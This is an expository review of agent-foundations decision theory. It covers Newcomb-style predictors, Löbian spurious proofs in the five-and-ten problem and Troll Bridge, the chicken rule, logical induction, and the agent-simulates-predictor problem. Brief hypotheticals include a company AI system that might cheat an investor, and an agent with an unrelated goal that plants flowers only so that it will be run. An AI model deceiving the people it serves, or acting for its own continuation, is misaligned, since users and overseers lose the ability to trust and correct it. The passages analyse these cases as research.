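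The agent already had the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty about which model was correct. Its success therefore came from evaluating whole policies, and an ordinary planner that did the same would also have taken one box.

Worst-case planning matters more in their other experiments, none of which includes a predictor. In one, the agent chooses between two slot machines. The probability of a payout is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first machine and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second, which guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. Some Bayesian agents did worse, but the researchers had made each of them certain of one extreme pair of probabilities. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine.

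In the most informative experiment, one machine pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%. In "risky" worlds, the player also sometimes loses 1,000 when using the better machine. The Bayesian agents start with an estimate of how common risky worlds are, while the infra-Bayesian agent does not assign them a probability. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for someone who knows which world they are in.

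| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| **99%** | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| **1%** | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| **1%** | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids the very large losses of a Bayesian with a badly wrong estimate, but does no better than one with a correct estimate. When nearly all worlds are safe, its caution gives it about a hundred times the regret of the well-informed Bayesian. The program handles only small sets of models and problems in which one round doesn't affect the next, so the experiments don't show how such an agent would cope with a demon whose methods it had to learn.

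## When an agent can prove facts about its own choice: the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge

An agent may also be able to predict its own choice, if it is a program that can read its own source code. To choose well, it still has to compare the act it will take with the alternatives. But the output of a deterministic program is a mathematical fact, so supposing that it returns something else means supposing something mathematically false, like 2 + 2 = 5.

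Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and so presumably could not have been fish. On the orthodox view, every counterpossible is true, so it is true both that if whales were fish, they would behave differently, and that if whales were fish, they would behave exactly as they do. An agent that evaluated its unchosen acts this way could assign any payoff to any of them.

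### An agent that searches for proofs

Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) describes a *proof-based agent* that compares its options anyway. The agent is a program that returns a number standing for an act. Another program, the world, calls the agent and returns the payoff. The agent can read the source code of both programs.

```
agent():
    search all proofs up to length N for theorems of the form
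        "agent() = a implies world() = u"
    return the a from the theorem with the largest u
```

"Implies" has its usual meaning in logic, where "X implies Y" is false only if X is true and Y is false. So if the agent doesn't take an act, any statement that the act implies a particular payoff is true. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, the agent easily proves that one-boxing implies $1,000,000 and that two-boxing implies $1,000, so it takes one box.

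If the agent's logic is consistent and N leaves room for the extra steps, the agent finds only one payoff for two-boxing. If it also proved a second payoff, such as $5, the two theorems would together imply that it doesn't two-box. From that, it could prove that two-boxing implies a billion dollars, and it would then two-box even though it had proved that it wouldn't. The agent can't use this argument to work out its own choice in advance, because the argument assumes that its logic is consistent, and Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

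The agent receives the payoff in the theorem it acts on, because its act makes the antecedent true. The payoffs it finds for other acts are harder to interpret. A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out that "if the agent had returned 1, the payoff would have been 5" has no clear meaning here, except that the search found the corresponding theorem.

### Taking $5 instead of $10

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant give it a slightly different program:

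```
agent():
    search proofs up to length N for theorems of the form
        "(agent() = 5 implies world() = x) and
         (agent() = 10 implies world() = y)"
    if one turns up with x > y: return 5
    otherwise: return 10

world():
    return agent()
```

If N is large enough, the agent takes the $5. This is surprising because $5 is not better than $10, so we would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10.

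The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. "If P is provable, then P is true" sounds like a truism for any statement P. Löb's theorem states that a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove this truism only for statements that it can also prove outright. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

P is therefore provable whenever the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

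Let P be the statement "if the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The agent's logic can prove the following:

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a theorem with x > y, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The world pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so "if it takes $10, it gets $0" is true because its antecedent is false.
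5. P is therefore true.

These steps establish only that P is true *if* it is provable. By Löb's theorem, proving this conditional is enough to make P provable. The agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5, which makes P true. If the agent's search is limited, the argument needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch has proved under some further assumptions.

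Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, but the agent still gets $5 less than it could have. Further thought doesn't help, and neither does experience, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would get.

This agent is easy to mislead because it takes the $5 as soon as one theorem favours it. Slepnev's agent compares all the theorems it finds, so the easy proof that taking the $10 yields $10 protects it, because a second theorem about the same act would lead to the contradiction described above. However, this protection is guaranteed only if the genuine proofs are no longer than N. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that starts with the shortest proofs and acts on the first comparison it finds. It takes the $10 in the simple world above. But if an equivalent world program is much harder to analyse, the genuine proofs get longer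 while the spurious ones hardly do, so the agent finds a spurious one first.

People seem to avoid this trap easily. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might make the odd prediction that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still sees that $5 is worse. A formal agent can make an equally odd prediction about taking the $10, and then it cannot discover its mistake.

### A rule against knowing one's own choice

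The spurious proof depends on the agent being able to prove that it won't take the $10. The *chicken rule* is meant to prevent this by making the agent immediately take any act it proves it won't take. An agent with a consistent logic can then never prove in advance that it will avoid an act.

In the five-and-ten problem, the rule blocks step 2. A proof of P, together with the easy proof that taking the $10 pays $10, would show that the agent doesn't take the $10. The rule would then make the agent take it. Slepnev's agent already follows a version of this rule, because a proof that it won't take some act would let it prove an enormous payoff for that act.

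Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that the rule causes a new problem. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". In the basic version, this means that the agent's logic, Peano arithmetic (PA, the standard axioms for the whole numbers), is inconsistent.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
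|---|---|---|
| **Cross** | +10 | −10 |
| **Don't cross** | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses the act with the highest payoff it can prove, and by default it doesn't cross. Let Q be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can prove the following:

1. Suppose Q is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. The agent can always prove that not crossing pays 0, so it must have found a proof that crossing pays 0 or 10.
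4. This proof and the proof of Q together show that the agent doesn't cross.
5. But the agent does cross, and PA can prove this by tracing the program's steps. PA therefore proves a contradiction.
6. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

So if Q is provable, crossing leads to −10, which is what Q states. PA therefore proves "if Q is provable, then Q is true", and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. The agent finds this proof and does not cross.

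*Troll Bridge* first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem inside that supposition. A commenter objected that this is not valid in general. The argument above avoids the problem by first supposing that Q is provable, because the theorem then applies to something PA has proved without any supposition.

### Whether the refusal is a mistake

A commenter called Gurkenglas thinks the agent's reasoning can be made to sound sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that its logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory go further and accept that the agent's choice controls whether PA is consistent.

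Demski agrees that an agent which acts only on proofs can't be expected to cross, because it can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would blow up. He compares the agent to a chess player who sees that putting her queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves. She reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She should work out where the move leads before treating it as evidence about how well she plays.

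He also calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion". In both problems, a hidden fault makes an act more likely and also causes harm, and the agent avoids the act even though avoiding it does not remove the fault. Like evidential decision theory (EDT), a proof-based agent evaluates an act by adding it to what it already knows and working out what follows. Another commenter thinks that an observer who knew the agent's code and saw it start to cross would be right to predict an explosion, but that the agent would be wrong to use that prediction when deciding.

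The case against refusing to cross is stronger for an agent that can weigh risks. *Troll Bridge* describes an EDT agent that assigns probability zero to anything it can refute in its logic. If it assigns probability zero to crossing, it crosses, which is the chicken rule. If it assigns probability zero to not crossing, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it maximises expected utility, and doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

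Suppose it is provable that crossing leads to −10. The agent then values crossing at −10 and not crossing at 0, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing leads to −10. If we reduce the damage from 10 to 0.000001, the agent still gives up the 10 it would earn by crossing safely, because it is certain that the troll would blow up the bridge.

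In the discussion, Demski conceded that the proof-based agent's refusal might be sane, but he still thought the probabilistic agent was "completely wrong". This seems right, because a program that can weigh risks shouldn't give up 10 to avoid a negligible loss that it has no independent reason to expect. The probabilistic agent's deduction is valid, since an agent with exactly this program would be in trouble if it ever crossed. The fault is in the rule it uses to turn proofs into expectations about its acts, as it is for the agent that takes the $5.

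Making the agent cross by default doesn't remove the difficulty. In the probabilistic version, the troll can count a tie as another dumb reason to cross, and the same proof still works. Designers can't simply drop the chicken rule either, because that would bring back spurious proofs of the five-and-ten kind, which Demski considers much more common.

### Exploring at random

An agent that sometimes acts at random, like the epsilon-greedy learners in Death in Damascus, will eventually take the $10 and find that it pays $10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. Otherwise it can treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

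A little uncertainty about one's own act is not enough. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and believes it would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It can now assign a value to going right, but that value includes the other consequences of damaged circuits. If that is why it goes left, it has made the same kind of mistake as before.

Deliberate exploration has a different weakness, because a random act can have different consequences from the same act done habitually. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would never steal. A rare random theft might go unpredicted or unpunished, so the agent could learn from exploration that stealing is worthwhile. But if it adopted stealing as a policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire it.

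Exploration also fails in a version of Troll Bridge where the troll counts random crossing as a dumb reason too. If it is provable that crossing yields −10, the agent can cross only by exploring or because of the chicken rule, and the troll punishes both. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10. A reinforcement learner that never reasons about proofs can do better if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough, because it then crosses deliberately and keeps getting 10. If all its early crossings were random, however, it might also learn to avoid the bridge.

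### Assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

The EDT agent in *Troll Bridge* knows everything its logic implies, which no real agent does. A commenter suggested that an agent without this knowledge could consider crossing 99% likely to be safe, and so cross. Demski replied that this works only until the agent finds the proof, since it then has to become certain that crossing is bad.

*Logical induction* is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that combines it with exploration might cross safely for a long time, getting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. The post omits the derivation.

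Accurate probabilities don't guarantee good choices either. A commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a world where act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5. Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to "act 1 implies a payoff of 1" and 99% to "act 2 implies a payoff of 5". The agent takes act 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent didn't take act 1, so a test that penalises confidence in false statements wouldn't penalise these probabilities.

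Another proposal is for the agent to stop thinking before it reaches a harmful proof. Demski objects that the proof in Troll Bridge is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its other beliefs had become reliable. He prefers an agent that learns the consequences of its actions from experience. If it has crossed many similar bridges safely, it expects to cross this one safely too, and so it crosses. This solution requires letting the agent's expectations about its actions depart from what its logic implies.

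### Agents that predict their own actions

The universal agents of Meulemans and colleagues learn about their own behaviour by observing it, instead of proving theorems about their source code. Neither argument from Löb's theorem applies to them as it stands, but they still have to evaluate acts they don't expect to take.

Each hypothesis λ is a complete *universe*, which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its observations. The agent starts with a weight w(λ) for each universe and predicts with the weighted average, ρ. This average contains a self-model, ρ(a | h), which predicts the next action a from the history h, and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a), which predicts what the agent will then observe. After acting, the agent updates its weights even before it observes a result:

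w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

The agent gives more weight to universes that made its action likely. An earlier design called Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but keeps its beliefs about itself separate from those about the environment. The newer design updates both together, so an agent's own choice becomes evidence about similar agents.

The agent can use these predictions to choose in two ways. It can plan all its future actions using only the environment model, or it can look one step ahead, use the self-model to predict what it will do afterwards, and pick the action with the best predicted result. The self-model gradually learns to predict these choices, so each new choice builds on the improvements the agent already expects to make.

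The agent predicts accurately if it gives the true universe some positive weight, a condition the paper calls a *grain of truth*. Its total expected prediction error, measured in logarithmic units, is then at most −log w(λ), where w(λ) is the weight it gives the true universe λ. If several agents all meet this condition, they come to predict one another correctly, including one another's predictions.

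The condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agents themselves. Suppose agent 1 adds agent 2's policy to its hypotheses. This changes agent 1's predictions and may change its best policy, which agent 2 must then add to its hypotheses, and so on. The agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents that result from using it. Such a set is a fixed point, like a consistent prediction.

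Meulemans and colleagues construct such sets in two ways. One uses a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions about the output probabilities of programs, including programs that consult the same device. The other uses their own *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor itself. They prove that such a predictor exists.

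To evaluate an act it doesn't expect to take, the agent needs every act to have a positive probability under ρ. The paper calls this a *grain of uncertainty*. Including one universe in which everything happens at random ensures this. The agent then works out what it would observe in the universes where it takes the act.

Suppose each of two agents thinks the other may be an exact copy. They play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, caring only about the current round, with payoffs of 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Each assigns a prior probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same distribution. Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from this distribution defects in every round so far when its opponent does too. After a run of mutual defection, each agent cooperates once

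α > m / (1 + m),

which is when it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy. Before the first round, m is 1, so α must be above one half. If m has fallen to 0.25, α only needs to be above 0.2. Each agent evaluates cooperation, which neither has yet tried, by considering what a copy would do in a universe where it cooperates. If α is too low, they defect forever.

An agent that is certain of what it will do still faces a difficulty, because every other act then has probability zero. Meulemans and colleagues define the value of such an act as the limit of its values in a series of models where its probability is small and shrinks towards zero. If two cooperating copies of an agent use models in which one defects only if the other does too, each values defecting at 1 and cooperating at 2, so they keep cooperating.

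The answer depends on which series of models the agent uses. If the small probability goes mainly to one player defecting alone, defecting looks worth 3. Both series end with the same prediction, that both players will cooperate, so the agents can't tell which series is right from anything they observe while cooperating. The paper also defines an equilibrium in which all the agents share a probability distribution over possible universes and use it to evaluate unexpected acts. This makes their answers agree, but someone has to supply the distribution.

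Slight uncertainty doesn't prevent the mistake in the five-and-ten problem either. Suppose an agent assigns 98% to a universe in which it takes $5 and gets it, 0.5% to one in which it takes $10 and gets it, and 1.5% to one in which it takes the $10 because of a malfunction and ends up with nothing. Given that it takes the $10, the chance of a malfunction is 75%, so the agent values taking the $10 at only $2.50. It takes the $5, as it predicted, and doesn't observe what would have happened if it had taken the $10.

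## When the agent can simulate its predictor

In the usual Newcomb's problem, the agent can only guess what the predictor forecast. But if the predictor is a program, an agent with a copy of it and a fast enough computer can run it and learn the forecast before choosing. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, noticed that this ability can make an agent poorer. Vladimir Slepnev wrote up the problem in 2011 as *agent simulates predictor*.

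Drescher's agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and has much more computing power than the predictor. The predictor can't run the agent's program in full, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much computing power it has. The agent simulates the predictor and learns the forecast, so it is certain what box B contains, whichever act it considers. Taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better. The predictor can work this out from general principles, so it forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000. The agent would have received $1,000,000 if it had followed a decision theory that takes only box B here and the predictor could tell that it would.

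UDT can handle a forecast that it sees through a transparent box, because it chooses a policy before taking its observations into account. Here, though, the agent learns the forecast by calculation, and UDT still uses every mathematical fact it can work out, including the output of the predictor's program. The agent could be made to ignore some mathematical facts too, but it needs others to work out what its policies lead to, and nobody has found a general rule for which ones it should ignore.

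A person in the agent's position might decide not to run the simulation. Slepnev replied that the challenge is to find a general theory that leads an agent to this choice without special instructions. An agent using the formal versions of UDT he had in mind can't decide to stop thinking. It also fails to prove that one-boxing would lead to a forecast of one-boxing, because it doesn't know that it will use only a small part of its computing power before it acts.

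Some people deny that the agent makes a mistake. They argue that the story stipulates a predictor that forecasts two-boxing whatever the agent decides, so it might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, and the agent would gain nothing by giving up $1,000. The usual reply is that the predictor reasons about the agent's decision theory and would have made a different forecast for a different kind of agent. That is true, but an agent that already knows the forecast can't change it. The two sides disagree about whether the agent should choose as if it didn't know the forecast.

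### Swapping the axioms

The mathematician Patrick LaVictoire wrote out two formal models in which one party has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. In one, which is Slepnev's, the agent takes both boxes, and in the other, which LaVictoire added, it takes one. The weaker axioms are Peano arithmetic (PA), which the agent in Troll Bridge also uses, and the stronger ones are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC can prove that PA is *sound*, meaning that whatever PA proves about the whole numbers is true, but PA can't even prove that ZFC is consistent.

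Both models rely on a lemma. Let A be a program that outputs 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that A stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

A outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that A outputs 1.

If PA proves that A outputs 1, then A outputs 1, because PA is sound. Conversely, if A outputs 1, PA can prove it by tracing the program until it halts. That PA proof may be enormous, because it has to record every step. The ZFC proof of the lemma's statement only has to show that such a PA proof would exist, so its length grows roughly with the logarithm of N.

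In both models, the predictor looks for a proof that the agent will take one box or a proof that it will take both. It fills box B only if it finds a proof of one-boxing. The agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then for a proof that some act pays $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the first act for which it finds such a proof. If it finds none, it takes both boxes.

| | Agent uses ZFC, predictor uses PA | Agent uses PA, predictor uses ZFC |
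|---|---|---|
| **Agent searches** | ZFC proofs up to length N | all PA proofs |
| **Predictor searches** | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N |
| **What the agent can prove** | box B is full if and only if it takes one box | box B is empty |
| **Result** | one box, $1,000,000 | both boxes, $1,000 |

When the agent uses ZFC, it reasons as follows:

1. By the lemma, the agent takes one box if and only if PA proves that it does.
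2. The predictor fills box B if and only if it finds such a proof.
3. One-boxing therefore pays $1,000,000, and two-boxing pays $1,000.

If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000. Such a proof would make the agent two-box, so the predictor would leave box B empty, and ZFC could then disprove the proof's conclusion. The agent next searches for a proof that some action pays $1,000,000, finds one for one-boxing, and takes one box. Every step of this run is provable in PA, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent one-boxes and fills box B.

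After the swap, the predictor is the one that can apply the lemma, this time to its own program:

1. Whatever the predictor forecasts, the agent can prove it in PA by tracing the predictor's program.
2. If the forecast is one-boxing, the agent proves that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and takes both boxes.
3. If the forecast is two-boxing, the agent finds no proof of a payoff above $1,000, proves that two-boxing pays $1,000, and again takes both boxes.
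4. ZFC can prove all of this quickly, so the predictor proves that the agent takes both boxes and leaves box B empty.

After the swap, the agent can no longer prove that box B is full if and only if it takes one box. To prove this, it would need to know that ZFC's conclusions about it are true, which PA can't establish. It would also need to know that if it took one box, ZFC would have a proof of this of length at most N. But a proof that short can't trace the agent's own search, which is far too long. The agent can prove only what the predictor's program actually outputs, and it then treats that output as fixed.

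A program can't finish searching infinitely many proofs, so a working version of the agent with PA would need a very large limit on its search. LaVictoire's *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* removes the need for a limit by giving both parties *halting oracles*, idealised devices that report whether a search will ever succeed. The outcomes are the same as with limits, so the result doesn't depend on their exact values.

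The agent still has some reason to take both boxes and get the $1,000, because it doesn't know that the predictor's axioms are consistent. If they are inconsistent, the predictor could prove anything about the agent, and its forecast might have nothing to do with what the agent does. A commenter raised this point but was also worried by what the agent can prove. Since the agent doesn't take one box, "if it takes one box, it gets $0" and "if it takes one box, it gets $1,000,000" are both true in the logical sense of "if". The agent proves only the first, so it can't tell from its proofs that anything is wrong.

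### How a player can gain from a rival's simulation

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which the better predictor does worse. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human perfectly, and the human knows this. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because a larger number would leave it with nothing. She gets $9 and the agent gets $1. Asking for all $10 would be risky, because the agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote and would have no reason to write 0.

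Soares and Fallenstein credit the game to Slepnev's 2011 post. A participant in the discussion of Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* could not find it in that post and believes he was the first to propose it. He also thinks Drescher's problem is a simplified version of this kind of bargaining, much as Newcomb's problem simplifies the prisoner's dilemma.

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* reduces the game to numbers from 0 to 3. If the players consider only 1 and 2, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

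| | B writes 1 | B writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A writes 1** | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| **A writes 2** | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

If B can simulate A, then A should write 2, and B will write 1. Despite the title, the game is closer to Chicken than to a prisoner's dilemma, as a commenter pointed out. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is better whatever the other player does, whereas here the best reply to 2 is 1. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so a driver who has visibly committed to going straight wins against any opponent who would rather swerve than crash.

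The human in the number game makes no formal commitment, but the agent will foresee whatever she decides, so the effect is the same as if she wrote her number in full view and left the room. The agent's superior computing power therefore makes it move second in a game where moving first is an advantage. Another commenter argued that stupidity can be an advantage, since a car with a rock on its accelerator will beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. But the human needs to understand the agent well enough to know how it will respond, so someone who wrote 5 without thinking would gain nothing from the agent's ability to simulate her.

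Simulation can also help both sides. Suppose Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI system invest it. If the system is honest, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it equally. If it isn't, the company takes everything. Alice has good reason to refuse, because the company would gain more by cheating. If she can run the system first and see what it would do, the company does better by supplying an honest one, because she wouldn't give her money to a dishonest one. The company therefore benefits from letting Alice see that its system is honest. The human in the number game also benefits from being simulated, but there the simulation reveals her greed.

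### Deciding before the simulation is finished

Most proposed solutions are meant to keep the agent from using the forecast too soon. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Vladimir Nesov has the agent take both boxes if it can prove, within a certain number of steps, that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. This resembles the chicken rule, under which an agent takes any act it proves it won't take. If the predictor is reliable and forecasts one-boxing, the agent can't find such a proof in time, because finding it would make the forecast false. The agent may still be able to prove what it needs, which is that the predictor forecasts one-boxing *if* the agent takes one box. When Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't just forecast two-boxing, Nesov replied that the rule is meant to keep the forecast of one-boxing unknown to the agent, and doesn't prevent the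 predictor from making it.

Alex Mennen proposed an algorithm that estimates the probabilities of mathematical statements and tries to settle on an act early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning. If the predictor has stronger axioms, the agent has to believe that they are probably consistent. But it might then treat its own two-boxing as evidence that they are inconsistent, and so misjudge how much it would get by two-boxing. Mennen acknowledged that he had no proof that the algorithm avoids this. He thought it might behave sensibly only if the agent didn't trust itself too much, but this lack of trust would be disastrous for an agent that has to plan a series of decisions.

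Mennen's algorithm also has trouble when the agent needs the simulation for something else. For example, the agent might have to submit a correct simulation of the predictor along with its choice of boxes. It would then have to split its output, choosing the boxes first and simulating the predictor later. Mennen thought a modified algorithm could do this by leaving the simulation to a simpler subprogram. He had no good answer for a case in which the result of the simulation is used as a key.

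Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, makes the early decision a general part of how the agent chooses. His agent has time to run n stages of logical induction. After a much smaller number of stages, f(n), it stops to choose a policy:

π* = the policy π with the highest expected utility according to the beliefs at stage f(n), given that the agent adopts π

The agent then runs the remaining stages and takes the action π* prescribes for its final beliefs. One of Demski's suggestions for f(n) is the logarithm of n, so an agent with a million stages would choose its policy after about 14 of them.

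In Demski's version of agent simulates predictor, the predictor runs the same kind of process for g(n) stages, where g(n) is smaller than n. The agent could therefore work out the forecast exactly. But if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the predictor can work out which policy the agent chooses, and the agent chooses it before knowing the forecast. The agent then still expects the box to be full if it adopts a one-boxing policy, so it adopts one. When it later learns the forecast, it follows the policy and takes one box anyway.

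The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Demski requires only that its forecasts eventually become correct if the agent settles into always taking one box or always taking both. The best policy depends on how the predictor uses its probabilities. If it fills box B whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can take one box just over 95% of the time and average about $1,000,050. If it puts in an amount proportional to the probability p of one-boxing, the agent expects

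$1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p),

so it should always take one box.

The same method handles a case in which the agent's existence depends on a prediction of its behaviour. A programmer wants an agent that plants flowers, and runs an agent's program only after checking that the agent will plant them. The agent has some unrelated goal, and planting flowers sets back that goal, though less than never existing would. If the agent chooses its policy before it knows whether the programmer will run it, it chooses to plant flowers. If its axioms or first observations already reveal that it exists, it chooses too late for this reasoning to apply.

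Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it works only if f is chosen well, and he has no principle for choosing it. The agent already knows the forecast if it chooses too late, and its beliefs are too crude for it to choose well if it chooses too early. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for such problems at the start and decide then how to handle them. Demski answered that its beliefs would not yet be good enough to recognise them.

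Richard Ngo later suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early stage. Martín Soto replied that adding stages makes the agent less likely to learn something too soon, but leaves more of the decision to a stage with almost no information. He considers the problem unsolvable in general, because choosing the right moment requires knowing in advance which information will be harmful.

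In the number game, two agents that choose their policies early could each decide to write 9, and both would get nothing. Demski expects the outcome to depend heavily on how early each agent chooses, but he doesn't know how such agents would play against each other. Choosing early succeeds in Newcomb's problem partly because the predictor isn't competing for the money.

### Repeated rounds and discounting

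An agent that plays many rounds against the same predictor may learn to take one box without any special treatment of mathematical facts. Suppose the predictor forecasts that the agent will do whatever it did in the previous round. Taking both boxes when box B is full gains $1,000 now but means finding box B empty next time. If the agent values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars today, it should keep taking one box when

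δ × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

which means when δ is above 0.001. With stakes of $1 and $3, δ has to be above one third. This is ordinary causal planning, because each act affects later forecasts.

Vanessa Kosoy, who studies agents using learning theory, argued in an exchange with Demski that an agent with a lower δ should take both boxes, because it prefers a small gain now to a large one later. She doesn't consider this a failure of its decision theory, since the agent gets what it prefers. The agents that interest her start out ignorant and have to care about the future, because otherwise they would have no time to learn.

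Demski agreed for the case where the predictor's first forecast is a random guess. But he asked her to imagine that the agent and predictor have each other's source code and both think for a while before the first round. The predictor could then be right from the start, because it could work through similar problems beforehand and learn from them. An agent that takes one box would find the million in the first round, so even an agent that cared only about that round would wish it were a one-boxer, and so its impatience can't explain why it takes both boxes.

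He also raised the case of an agent that knows it is facing its last such problem. It has no later forecasts to influence, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves box B empty. If the number of rounds is known, the same reasoning can extend to earlier rounds. The forecast for the last round no longer depends on what the agent does in the round before, so the agent has no reason to take one box then either, and so on back to the first round. This doesn't happen if the predictor merely copies the agent's previous act, because taking one box in the second-to-last round would still fill box B in the last.

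Kosoy objected that Demski's assumptions conflict. If the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, it can work out the forecast and do the opposite, so the predictor isn't guaranteed to be right in the first round. The agent must also have a way to learn that the predictor is reliable. If it learns this by meeting many predictors, it will again learn that one-boxing leads to full boxes. Demski replied that the agent could make itself unpredictable but has no motive to. He suggested that it might spend part of its thinking time practising on smaller problems of the same kind, and so discover that deciding early is sometimes better than thinking longer.

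Kosoy then sketched a model in which a learning agent could do this. The agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against a predictor that cooperates if it predicts that the agent will. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and any random numbers it will use, and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds unless the agent runs a program that needs more computation than the predictor has. If it fails, the predictor may, for example, defect. The agent can learn that if it cooperates and avoids such programs, the predictor will cooperate too. This belief describes only part of the world, but the agent can still use it to guarantee itself a payoff, as the infra-Bayesian agents do by planning for the worst case. If the agent can't exploit the predictor, this is the best payoff available, so it learns to cooperate.

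The agent might also learn exactly how its internal state determines the forecast. Kosoy argues that this wouldn't tempt the agent to defect, because it still wouldn't know which state it would be in. This knowledge would therefore guarantee it only the payoff for mutual defection.

Her model answers much of Demski's objection, because the reward for being predictable comes in the same round. The agent still needs a long future to learn the rule, but it no longer needs patience to follow the rule once it has learned it. The model works only if the agent considers it possible that running a program has side effects. An agent that assumed its own thinking used no resources and couldn't be observed would have no reason to avoid the computationally demanding simulation.

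### Whether the problem is fair

No decision theory can do well in every problem, because someone could always set up a problem that punishes its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares regard Newcomb's problem as fair because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not on how it reaches the decision. A problem that pays only agents who decide by picking the alphabetically first option is not fair in this sense. Leong asks whether the agent-simulates-predictor problem is fair. Its predictor can follow simple reasoning but not a long simulation, so it might make different predictions about two agents that would both take one box.

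One participant answered that the agent-simulates-predictor problem falls outside the three classes of fair problems he had defined for UDT: single-player games, programs with access to a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. He regards the three classes as essentially equivalent. He had not found a satisfactory class for ordinary programs with limited computing power, which is where the problem arises.

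Another participant describes a long series of these problems, in which the predictor uses logical induction and both parties know what happened in every earlier case. The predictor eventually learns what the agent does, even if it can't follow the agent's source code. Then only the agent's policy matters, so the problem looks fair. This argument applies to the later cases in the series, but it gives little reason to think the problem is fair to an agent that the predictor has never seen before.

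The participant who claims credit for the number game sees no use in excluding such problems, since similar situations arise in real bargaining and a better theory might handle them. Leong suspected that a theory that did well on them would do worse elsewhere. The reply was that if different theories suit these problems and the rest, an agent could first work out which kind it faces and then apply the right theory. This is hard here because recognising the problem takes computation, which the agent must finish before it learns the forecast and while the predictor can still follow it.

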